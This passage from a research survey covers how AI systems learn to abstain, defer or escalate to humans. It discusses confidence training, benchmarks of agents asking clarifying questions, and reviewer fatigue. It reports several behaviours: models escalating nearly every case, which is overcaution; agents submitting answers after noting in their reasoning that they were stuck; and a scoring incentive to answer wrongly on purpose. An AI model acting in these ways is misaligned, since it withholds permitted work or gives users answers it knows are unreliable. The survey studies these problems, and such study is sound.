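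Neither method can make the classifier specialise in cases the expert finds hard. In the earlier example with two scanning machines, thresholding the classifier's confidence gives 70% accuracy overall, the same as training with the joint cross-entropy loss. A deferral rule trained on the classifier's mistakes would send the new machine's scans, which the classifier always misreads, to the radiologist. This would raise accuracy to 85%, but reaching 100% would require a different classifier.

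### Training a confidence report

Che and colleagues apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. During training, the model answers every question and also reports its confidence, u. In use, the system withholds any answer with u below the threshold λ/(1 + λ). The model never samples an abstention in training, so abstentions can't crowd out its answers.

The confidence u is trained with a Brier score, 1 − (Y − u)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the slope of the average score with respect to u is 2(p − u), which pushes u towards p. This push doesn't fade when u is very low, whereas the push on a gate fades when the gate has almost stopped answering.

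But the Brier score alone gives the model a reason to answer badly. A model that reports its true chance of being right scores 1 − p(1 − p) on average. That is 0.79 at p = 0.3 but 1.00 at p = 0, so on a hard question the model gains by making sure its answer is wrong and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues therefore add w points for each right answer:

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | With w = 1 | With w = 2 |
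|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

At a fixed confidence u, the slope of the average reward with respect to p is w − 1 + 2u. If w = 1, the slope is zero when u = 0, so the reward gives a model with zero confidence no incentive to improve. Any w above 1 keeps the slope positive at every confidence level.

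The threshold also has to stay out of training. In a simulation, Che and colleagues made the Brier score constant below the threshold, which removed the gradient there. The learned confidence drifted to the threshold, and the resulting policy never did better than one trained on the full score. At λ = 4.5, the policy trained on the full score answered 44.2% of questions and earned 0.194 points per question, close to the best possible 0.199. The simulated model trained to abstain had answered none at that λ.

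They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with w = 2 on the mix of questions that had made it stop answering when it could abstain. Over three runs, coverage rose from 47% to 78–81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the mean squared error of its confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with Qwen2.5-7B ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and an error of 0.05.

These runs avoided collapse, but they are weak evidence that the models learned which answers to withhold. If the accuracy and the confidence error come from the same questions, the smaller model could have reached an error of 0.21 by always reporting 69%, and the larger one about 0.06 by always reporting 94%. Che and colleagues say the readout limited the smaller model. The readout was a linear function of the model's internal state after it read the question, rather than a number the model wrote. Before training, this function let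 through only 47% of the questions that the model could answer correctly more than 90% of the time.

### Answering better or abstaining better

Zhang and colleagues ask what models learn when they are trained to abstain. At a fixed coverage, a model can lower its risk by getting more answers right or by choosing better which ones to withhold. Let C be the coverage and D the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. Then

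risk = (original error rate − net corrections − (1 − C) × D) / C,

where net corrections are wrong answers that training fixed minus right answers that it broke, as a share of all questions.

Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 30 questions, including 24 that it used to get wrong, and makes four net corrections on the other 70. It now gets 12 of those 70 wrong, a risk of 17.1%. If the original model had abstained on the same 30 questions, it would have got 16 of the 70 wrong, a risk of 22.9%.

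Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues that rewards right answers, abstentions and wrong answers with 1, 0 and −1. They used three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions the original model got wrong. They compared this with withholding the original model's least confident answers, at the same coverage:

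- With the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence, 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong.
- Asking the model whether its answer was true, and using the probability of "True", raised this to 74.8%.
- Semantic entropy raised it to 84.6%. This method samples ten more answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

TruthRL therefore chose when to abstain no better than the best of these estimators. It still had lower risk, 26.9% against 31.3%, because it answered better. (The split judges each abstention by the original model's answer. If training taught the model to answer a question and it abstained anyway, the abstention still counts as a good choice.)

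This suggests training only for accuracy and using a confidence threshold to decide when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues call this method TAPS, for "train for accuracy, then post-hoc select". They train the model using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then fit a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether the answer is right from the model's internal state at the end of its response. Each row of the table gives average risks at the trained abstainer's coverage. R-Tuning teaches a model to label its answers "sure" or "unsure", and UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the scores of abstentions during training.

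| Trained abstainer | Its risk | Original model with probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS clearly beats R-Tuning and UCPO, but its risk is on average only 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it won 17 of the 27 comparisons. The whole lead over TruthRL comes from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, where TAPS's risk was 5.1 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher.

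The ability to adjust coverage is a stronger argument for TAPS. Raising TruthRL's abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5 moves the ideal threshold from 0.25 to 0.75, but coverage changed by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen3-8B answered 79% of questions at the lowest reward and 77% at the highest. The policies still chose between answering and abstaining, so they had not collapsed in the sense used here.

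GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which probably explains much of this. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and one abstention. If the abstention's reward is 0, its score is about +2. If its reward is −0.9, the differences between rewards and their spread both shrink by a factor of ten, so the score is still about +2. The difference disappears only at −1. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with five different abstention rewards. The model answered almost everything at −1, much less at −0.9, and showed no steady trend between −0.9 and 0.

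A threshold can also make a trained abstainer more cautious. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on two of the three datasets. But the threshold can't raise coverage, because TruthRL produces no answer to the questions it declines.

### Keeping the decision inside the model

Confidence methods usually need a finished answer to assess, but an agent may have to change course before then to avoid doing something it can't undo. Mohamadi and colleagues give another argument for training the deferral decision directly, based on Vladimir Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem than necessary. A system that only has to decide whether to answer under one fixed trade-off between errors and deferrals doesn't need accurate probabilities for every question.

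Arora and colleagues train the decision with GracefulRL, the method whose objective the previous section introduced:

(1 − f) × log P(success) + f × log(1 − P(error)).

An ordinary policy gradient pushes towards success in proportion to P(success). If the model falls back 99.9% of the time and succeeds the rest of the time, that push is a thousandth of full strength. Taking the logarithm cancels this factor, because the slope of log P(success) is the slope of P(success) divided by P(success), so the push from the first term keeps its full weight of 1 − f. The second term can't cancel that push, because its own is proportional to P(error)/(1 − P(error)), which approaches zero as the fallback rate approaches 100%. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient doesn't vanish as long as some change to the parameters would still make success more likely.

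The proof applies to the exact gradient, but training has to estimate the gradient from samples. If the probability of success is 0.001, a group of 32 attempts contains a success only about 3% of the time. The average update therefore still shrinks once successes are rarer than about one per group, which is consistent with the collapses in SafeMaze with small groups.

The objective also favours a different policy from the reward it replaces. Suppose a model attempts a problem with probability A, and its attempts succeed with probability p. If it can't tell which attempts will succeed, the objective is highest at

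A = (1 − f)/(1 − p),

or at A = 1 if p is at least f. Above the threshold the model always attempts the problem, as it should. Below it, the model should always fall back, but the objective keeps some attempts going. At f = 0.8 and p = 0.2, it attempts a quarter of the time and earns 0.65 points on average, compared with 0.80 for always falling back. The extra attempts give training some successes to learn from, at the expense of the stated reward.

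Results on AIME, a mathematics competition, show a similar trade-off. Arora and colleagues trained one Qwen3-4B model with five values of f, each with its own instruction about how cautious to be. Between the least and the most cautious settings, the error rate fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The success rate at the most cautious setting was therefore at most 17.8%. With f = 0.8, that earns at most 0.76 points per problem, less than always falling back. The most cautious setting is better than abstaining on every problem only if a wrong answer loses fewer points than about two right answers earn. It is still a large improvement over the least cautious setting for a user who wants most of the solutions the model can find and far fewer wrong ones.

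Changing the instruction also changed how often this model answered, which weakens the argument that learned abstention permanently sets coverage. Mohamadi and colleagues had less success with the same approach. They trained one model with penalties from 0 to 10 and stated the penalty in the prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across models trained separately for each penalty.

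In Minesweeper, rewarding the fallback also made the model better at winning. Arora and colleagues trained on puzzles designed for eight moves and tested on 500 puzzles designed for twelve. A model rewarded only for winning won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%, while GracefulRL at f = 0.5 won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The model rewarded only for winning made most of its errors late in the game, when a risky move was often its only remaining chance of a reward. Arora and colleagues suggest that caution keeps the board in states from which the model can still win. At f = 0.25, however, the model won slightly less often than with no fallback reward.

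A system can also apply a threshold before it finishes an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict, from a model's internal state after each token, whether the final answer would be right. The system stops as soon as the prediction falls below the fallback reward, which the designer can change without retraining. They prove that with exact predictions, this rule never scores worse on average than always finishing. It can still stop too early, because a solution that seems likely to fail may turn out to be right.

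On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3 got 16% of answers right without abstaining. When the system abstained on 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for baselines such as deciding whether to abstain based on the question alone. Qwen2.5 got 43% right without abstaining and 91% with the same rate of abstention, compared with 75% for the baselines. Davidov and colleagues tested text generation, but the same rule might work before each action of an agent. Minesweeper-like tasks would be a harder test because a mistake there can't be withheld.

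### Why the comparisons disagree

Arora et al. and Mohamadi et al. both report that their methods outperform RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani et al. developed to train models to state their confidence. Zhang et al. compared other methods and report the opposite ranking.

| Study | Tasks | Trained abstention | Thresholded confidence | Compared on | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
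| Arora and colleagues | Mathematics | GracefulRL | RLCR | Success and error rates at varying caution | Trained abstention |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Mathematics | Error penalties from 0 to 10 | RLCR-style model | Average score at each penalty | Equal at λ = 0, trained abstention above |
| Zhang and colleagues | Factual questions | R-Tuning, TruthRL, UCPO | Accuracy training plus probe | Risk at the same coverage | Thresholded confidence, on average |

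RLCR's reward, Y − (Y − u)², is the same as Che and colleagues' reward with w = 1, apart from a constant. This is the borderline case in which a model with zero confidence has no incentive to improve. In Arora and colleagues' tests, the 4-billion-parameter RLCR model's accuracy on AIME peaked around step 400 and then fell, while its confidence kept getting more accurate. They used the model from step 800, which had the highest RLCR reward on a separate set of problems. The weak incentive could explain why accuracy stopped rising, but not why it fell, because the reward never favours wrong answers at w = 1. The smaller RLCR model was also limited by using only three confidence values.

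GracefulRL therefore beat a model that had become worse at answering. GracefulRL's training objective, unlike RLCR's, also gives extra weight to rare successes, which can improve accuracy whether or not the model is allowed to abstain. Arora and colleagues suggest that training RLCR with a similar objective might preserve its accuracy. Fitting a probe to their model trained only for success would more closely test whether to learn deferral or set the threshold later.

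Mohamadi and colleagues set RLCR's threshold at λ/(1 + λ), as Chow's rule requires. A designer would do the same, but this threshold depends on accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. At λ = 10 the threshold is about 0.91, so a model that reports 0.85 when it is right 95% of the time would withhold answers it should give. Choosing the threshold on separate data, or comparing the methods at the same coverage, would remove this disadvantage.

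Training separately for each penalty helped at only some penalties in the tests. The copy trained with λ = 1 got 87.6% of problems right and 6.3% wrong, and by the reported figures it also scored highest at penalties of 2 and 5. The copy trained with λ = 0 did slightly better when errors carried no penalty, getting 88.5% of problems right. At a penalty of 10, the copy trained for that penalty averaged about 0.35 points per problem, compared with 0.30 for the next best.

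Zhang and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because every method started from the same models, trained on the same questions, and was compared at exactly the same coverage. But they tested only short factual questions, and none of their trained abstainers used an objective like GracefulRL's. TruthRL is close to Mohamadi and colleagues' method at λ = 1, but only TruthRL's training divided by the spread of rewards.

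The source of the confidence may matter as much as the training. Che and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kumaran and colleagues that a language model's stated confidence tracks its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. If so, a mistake the model is firmly committed to will pass any reasonable threshold. Semantic entropy may have the same weakness, since a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times looks certain. A probe learns from graded answers, so it can use other signs of error, but it needs those grades and may fail on unfamiliar questions.

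Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this concern. Accuracy training often made Llama's own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, while a probe refitted after training held up much better. But the finding about stated confidence may apply less to RLCR, which also trains confidence on whether answers are correct.

The studies don't contradict each other, because none of them compares GracefulRL with an accurate model and a good probe. For single answers that developers can grade, accuracy training followed by a threshold is the better default. In the most careful comparison, it did about as well as the trained abstainers or better, and it lets the designer change later how readily the system defers. The case for learning the decision is stronger when a system has to act in steps it can't undo. GracefulRL's Minesweeper result shows that training the decision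 can work in that setting, but it doesn't show whether a threshold on the estimated chance of success before each move would work as well.

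## Do AI agents escalate at the right times?

Most people who deploy an AI agent don't know what rewards it was trained on, but they can measure when it hands decisions over. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this for eight models, two from each of four families. The models had to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

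In each test, the model read a case and made a prediction, then chose in a second turn whether to implement that prediction or escalate to a human. Most prompts also included a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. A model may escalate because it has low confidence in its prediction or a high threshold for acting, and the hint helps to isolate the threshold.

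Every model escalated less often as the stated accuracy rose, so none of them followed a constant policy on these tasks. But their overall escalation rates were very different. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. The last column below uses the earlier threshold formula to convert that accuracy into a price.

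| Model | Implied threshold | Cost of an error, in escalations, at which this threshold is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line predicts mostly escalation even when the model's prediction is certain to be right. The better guess on a yes-or-no question is right at least half the time, so a threshold of 53% leaves few cases that the model would usually escalate. The prompts in this test didn't specify how to weigh a mistake against an escalation, so most of these thresholds would be right for someone. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and left its instructions unchanged could get a much less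 cautious agent. Caution didn't vary consistently with model size, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one and the larger GPT model was less cautious.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints to find out how accurate the models took themselves to be. If a model escalates 30% of cases without a hint, and also 30% when the hint gives an accuracy of 85%, its implied self-estimate is 85%. These estimates averaged between 76% and 97% for the different models, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. (The method assumes that a hint changes only a model's estimate and leaves its threshold alone.)

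If an agent always overestimates its accuracy by 20 percentage points and acts when its estimate is above 75%, it acts whenever its real chance of being right is above 55%. Raising the threshold to 95% would correct this. Moving one threshold can't correct GPT-5-mini's errors. The model's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated itself by up to 38 points on some loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 points on some comments.

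Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small, came close to always escalating on a fifth set of questions, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. They escalated about 98% of cases with a hint and nearly all without one. They predicted roughly 70% of people's choices correctly. Unless they could tell which predictions were reliable, always escalating was right if an error is more than about three and a half times as bad as an escalation.

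### Knowing the cost without knowing the odds

In a further test, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong decision is four times as bad as an escalation, so the models should escalate when their chance of being right is below 75%. The table gives the share of decisions that were right by this threshold, with the accuracy hints included.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
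| No cost stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers used worked examples to train the smaller Qwen model to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by how many times worse an error is than an escalation, and escalate if the result is above 1. The model then made the right decision essentially every time, for six different values of this ratio and on the film questions, which the training had left out.

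Without the hints, its score on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually a figure between 75% and 85%. Suppose it always used 80%, which implies a 20% chance of error. If an error is 2, 4 or 8 times as bad as an escalation, the expected harm from acting is 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 times the harm from escalating. The model would therefore act on every case when an error is 2 or 4 times as bad, and escalate every case when it is at least 8 times as bad.

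This still scores well at extreme error penalties, where the same choice is right for most cases. When an error counted as much as four escalations, only 48–68% of the model's decisions were right, not much better than chance. The training had taught the model to apply Chow's rule to a number it was given, but not to estimate that number itself, and an agent at work is rarely given it.

Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven models the penalty for errors but gave them no information about accuracy. The models almost never abstained, even at a penalty of 100. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical questions, no model abstained under any of the five prompts, across about 70,000 answers. The models got between 6% and 36% of these questions wrong, so at a penalty of 25 or more, every model would have scored better by always abstaining.

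The policy was less rigid on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no stated penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat went from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both models were right to abstain more, but the increase was not nearly large enough, since at a penalty of 100 a model should answer only when it is at least 99% confident. All eleven models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

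Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others in these tests, but reasoning helped a lot when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju stated the cost. The accuracy hints could explain the difference, because they reduce the decision to arithmetic, but the models and tasks also differed. A missing accuracy estimate can't explain every failure, though. On an ambiguous question about salaries, with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 worked out that "I don't know" was the safest reply, wrote it down, and then gave a wrong answer.

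### Noticing that something is missing

All these tests offer the model an explicit choice between acting and handing over. An agent in the middle of a long task has to notice for itself that it needs help. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 150 software tasks and 150 tasks that require a database query. In each task, annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information, which the paper calls blockers. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing details, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and the rest are contradictions.

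Many blockers become apparent only after the agent starts work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of blockers it resolved by asking fell from 63% to 11%. Agents ask questions through a tool that uses another language model to compare each question with the list of blockers. The tool returns the missing information if the question targets a blocker, and "irrelevant question" otherwise.

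The main measure, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that target a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers that the agent resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that never asks has a recall of 0, so its Ask-F1 is 0. One that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but the agent's Ask-F1 is 14.5%, because Ask-F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower number.

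Like other scores, Ask-F1 implies a threshold for when a question is worth asking. If each relevant question resolves a different blocker, the score equals 2r/(n + k), where r is the number of relevant questions, n the number of questions and k the number of blockers. One more question raises the score on average if its chance of being relevant is more than half the current score. The threshold is therefore 20% for an agent scoring 40%, and about 50% for an agent scoring close to 100%. It doesn't depend on the value of the person's time.

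The next table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask.

| Tasks | Model | Solved, full information | Solved, had to ask | Recall | Precision | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 1.0 |
| Database | GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 1.7 |
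| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 6.6 |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 4.5 |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 1.5 |
| Software | GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 1.8 |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 2.7 |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 4.7 |

The drop in solved tasks makes the agents look worse at asking than they are, because a task counts as solved only if the agent resolves every blocker. Suppose an agent has a 62% chance of resolving each of four blockers, independently. It has about a 15% chance of resolving all four in one attempt, and about a 38% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Claude's result on the database tasks was also 38%. Recall better measures how often agents fail to ask. The problem is serious on the software tasks, where every model left more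 than 60% of blockers unresolved.

Elfeki and colleagues also used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that they were missing information, and Gemini's questions on the database tasks were often too broad. Claude sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The researchers report this for 45% of one category of Claude's failures, but that figure comes from 20 database failures in which Claude had no tool for asking questions. When it had the tool, the figure was 40% of another 20 failures.

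### Complete agent products

Elfeki and colleagues ran every model inside the same research software. Commercial agents add their own instructions and tools, which also affect when the model asks. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested four complete agents on tasks from the same benchmark: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5, Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenCode with GLM 5.1. With default settings, they seldom asked questions. The first three have a built-in tool for doing so, but some of the products discourage or prevent its use once the agent moves from planning to implementation.

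The researchers then added a separate tool for asking questions and detailed instructions on when to use it. Codex solved 53% of tasks, up from 7%. The setup that helped it most included blunt wording, such as a warning that it would fail the task if it didn't ask, and its questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt, by the researchers' count. Claude Code improved only from 3% to 15%. It responded less to such warnings and more to a rule against inferring the missing details from existing code.

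Codex's result is good evidence against one kind of collapse. Its model could already ask useful questions, and new instructions and a separate tool got it to do so without further training. But instructions tuned on these tasks may not suit ordinary work. Every task in the benchmark has blockers, so asking at least one question is always right, and the benchmark wouldn't penalize an agent that also interrupted people when a task was clear.

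*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users. On information lookup tasks, where users most often leave requirements unsaid, only two models asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases: GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%). On tasks that involve taking an action, the agents checked with the user in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead. The agents therefore consulted users much more often when explicitly asked to than when the instructions had gaps.

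They also chose their questions badly. Of the models' 609 questions, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. Across runs of the same task, asking a question was associated with better results for four models and worse results for five. The simulated users were partly responsible, since 9% of their answers contradicted the task. HiL-Bench's tool always returns the correct information when it recognises a relevant question, so the benchmark probably overstates how much an agent gains by asking.

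### Training an agent to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and at the end earned the share of blockers it had found. With four blockers, a useful question is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so asking pays if the chance of hitting a new blocker is above about 15%. Most of the leading models' questions were well above that level of precision. If the Qwen model's were too, asking paid from the start of training, which made a drift into silence unlikely. (The researchers credit a rule that withholds the final reward from an agent that finds no blockers, but such an agent's share is already zero.)

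*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports in its summary that after training on 120 tasks in one domain, a model's Ask-F1 on 30 new tasks rose by 28 percentage points for databases and 17 for software. The model also solved more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on solving them. Training only on database tasks improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, but these gains were smaller.

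Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. Part of the gain could simply come from learning to use the tool more, which helps on any task with blockers. The model didn't just ask more questions, since its precision also rose in the domain it had trained on. But every task it trained on had something missing. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, a model trained only on buggy programs came to call every program buggy, and an agent trained only on incomplete tasks might similarly come to question every task.

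Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a model separately for what it asks and for whether it asks. They score a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a frozen reference model gives to the correct answer. They then add a bonus or a penalty for the decision whether to ask, based on whether the query is ambiguous. Their 7-billion-parameter model did better than the strongest existing method on three sets of questions, even though that method used a larger model. Models that were only prompted either asked vague questions or asked for clarification on every query. Asking on every query is one of the few clearly constant policies in this literature.

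### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, regularly measures how readily they guess on AA-Omniscience, the factual benchmark mentioned earlier. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. A model that always guesses has a rate of 100%, and one that declines whenever it would be wrong has a rate of 0%.

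In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. None of these models follows a constant policy of always deferring or never deferring.

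A high rate alone doesn't mean that a model's threshold is wrong. The October rates, accuracies and overall scores are enough to estimate how each model's answers divide.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% |

Which of the three models scores highest depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Opus does if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.6 points, Carbon if it loses between about 0.6 and 4, and Argon if it loses more. The differences partly reflect how much each model knows, so they don't show which one is best at recognising its own mistakes. That would require comparing the models' error rates when they answer the same share of questions.

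Guessing rates can change quickly from one release to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, its successor as OpenAI's top model, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined to answer, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that a model can know as much without guessing so often. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the benchmark in October, removing questions that had become too easy or public, so the earlier and later rates aren't strictly comparable. The revision seems to have made little difference to GPT-6 Astra, whose rate went from 51% to 50%.

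### Possible causes

A plausible reason so many agents don't ask questions is that their training rewards asking too little. Elfeki and colleagues point out that on the usual coding benchmarks, an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asks. If developers train on similar tasks and reward only the finished work, an agent gains nothing by asking unless the answer helps it finish, and in fully specified tasks it never does. Rarely asking would then be the correct policy for the training tasks, but the agent would carry it over to work where it is wrong. The models that Shi and colleagues trained only on answerable problems lost their tendency to refuse unanswerable ones in this way.

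This account doesn't explain why some models escalate even when the stated accuracy is close to 100%. It also can't fully explain commercial agents, because Codex's behaviour changed so much with new instructions and a separate tool for asking, even though the model stayed the same. In principle, the optimiser could also have stalled if a model stopped asking early in training.

Telling these causes apart requires knowing the reward used in training and how often the model asked as training progressed. Developers of leading models rarely publish either, so for most of the agents tested here, outsiders can measure a misplaced threshold but can't tell what caused it.

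## What changes when the expert is a person with limited time?

The thresholds so far assume that every handover carries the same penalty and that the expert's accuracy on a given case is fixed. Both assumptions are reasonable if the expert is another model, which can handle any number of cases without becoming less accurate. But people have other uses for their time, and may read the hundredth case less carefully than the first.

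In the earlier example, half of the cases are easy, 30% are medium and 20% are hard, and the system gets 95%, 70% and 40% of them right, respectively. Suppose that deferring is free and that the reviewer is right 97% of the time when the system defers almost nothing. Suppose also that the reviewer's accuracy falls by 4 percentage points for each additional 10% of all cases deferred, so that it is 0.97 − 0.4q when the system defers a share q.

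On any single case, even an easy one, the reviewer's 97% accuracy is better than the system's 95%, so deferring looks right. But if the system defers every case, the reviewer's accuracy drops to 57%, far below what the system achieves alone.

| Cases deferred | Share deferred | Reviewer's accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 76.5% |
| Hard only | 20% | 89.0% | 86.3% |
| Hard and just under half of medium | 34% | 83.5% | 87.1% |
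| Hard and medium | 50% | 77.0% | 86.0% |
| All | 100% | 57.0% | 57.0% |

Each deferred case makes the reviewer slightly worse on all the others, and these small losses add up to 0.4q. Another case is therefore worth deferring only if

(0.97 − 0.4q) − 0.4q > p(x).

The second 0.4q acts as a penalty on deferral, even though no one sets one explicitly. Under the best policy, the reviewer is still 13.5 percentage points more accurate than the system on the medium cases that the system keeps, but deferring more of them would lose at least as much accuracy on the other deferred cases as it gained.

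Measuring the reviewer's accuracy again after deployment helps, but it doesn't lead to the best policy. A designer who started by deferring everything would measure the reviewer's accuracy at 57% and switch to deferring only the hard cases. With fewer cases to review, the reviewer would then score 89%, which seems to justify deferring the medium cases too. That would lower the reviewer's accuracy to 77%, still above the system's 70%, so the designer would stop there, with a final accuracy of 86.0%.

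### The price of waiting

Even if reviewers stay accurate, cases may have to wait for them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can pass queries to an expert who is always right but works at a limited speed. In the main tests, the penalty is 1 point for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting query. One query arrives each round, and the expert finishes a review in 35% of rounds.

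If waiting carried no penalty, the system should defer whenever its chance of being right is below 0.75. But a query that joins an empty queue waits another 1.9 rounds on average, which adds a penalty of about 0.06 and lowers the threshold to 0.69. Saketos and colleagues prove that the threshold falls further as the queue grows, because a new query also delays later ones. So a query that is worth reviewing when the expert is free may not be when the expert is busy.

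Regret measures performance as the total cost above that of an ideal policy that knows from the start how accurate the model is at each confidence level. When the expert finished a review in only 20% of rounds, two methods that ignored the queue kept it full about half the time. Their regret was more than 200 times that of the best method that took the queue into account.

### How accuracy changes with volume

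Studies of radiologists suggest that declines like the one in the worked example do happen, though probably not of that size. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The study compared times of day, not workloads. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings.

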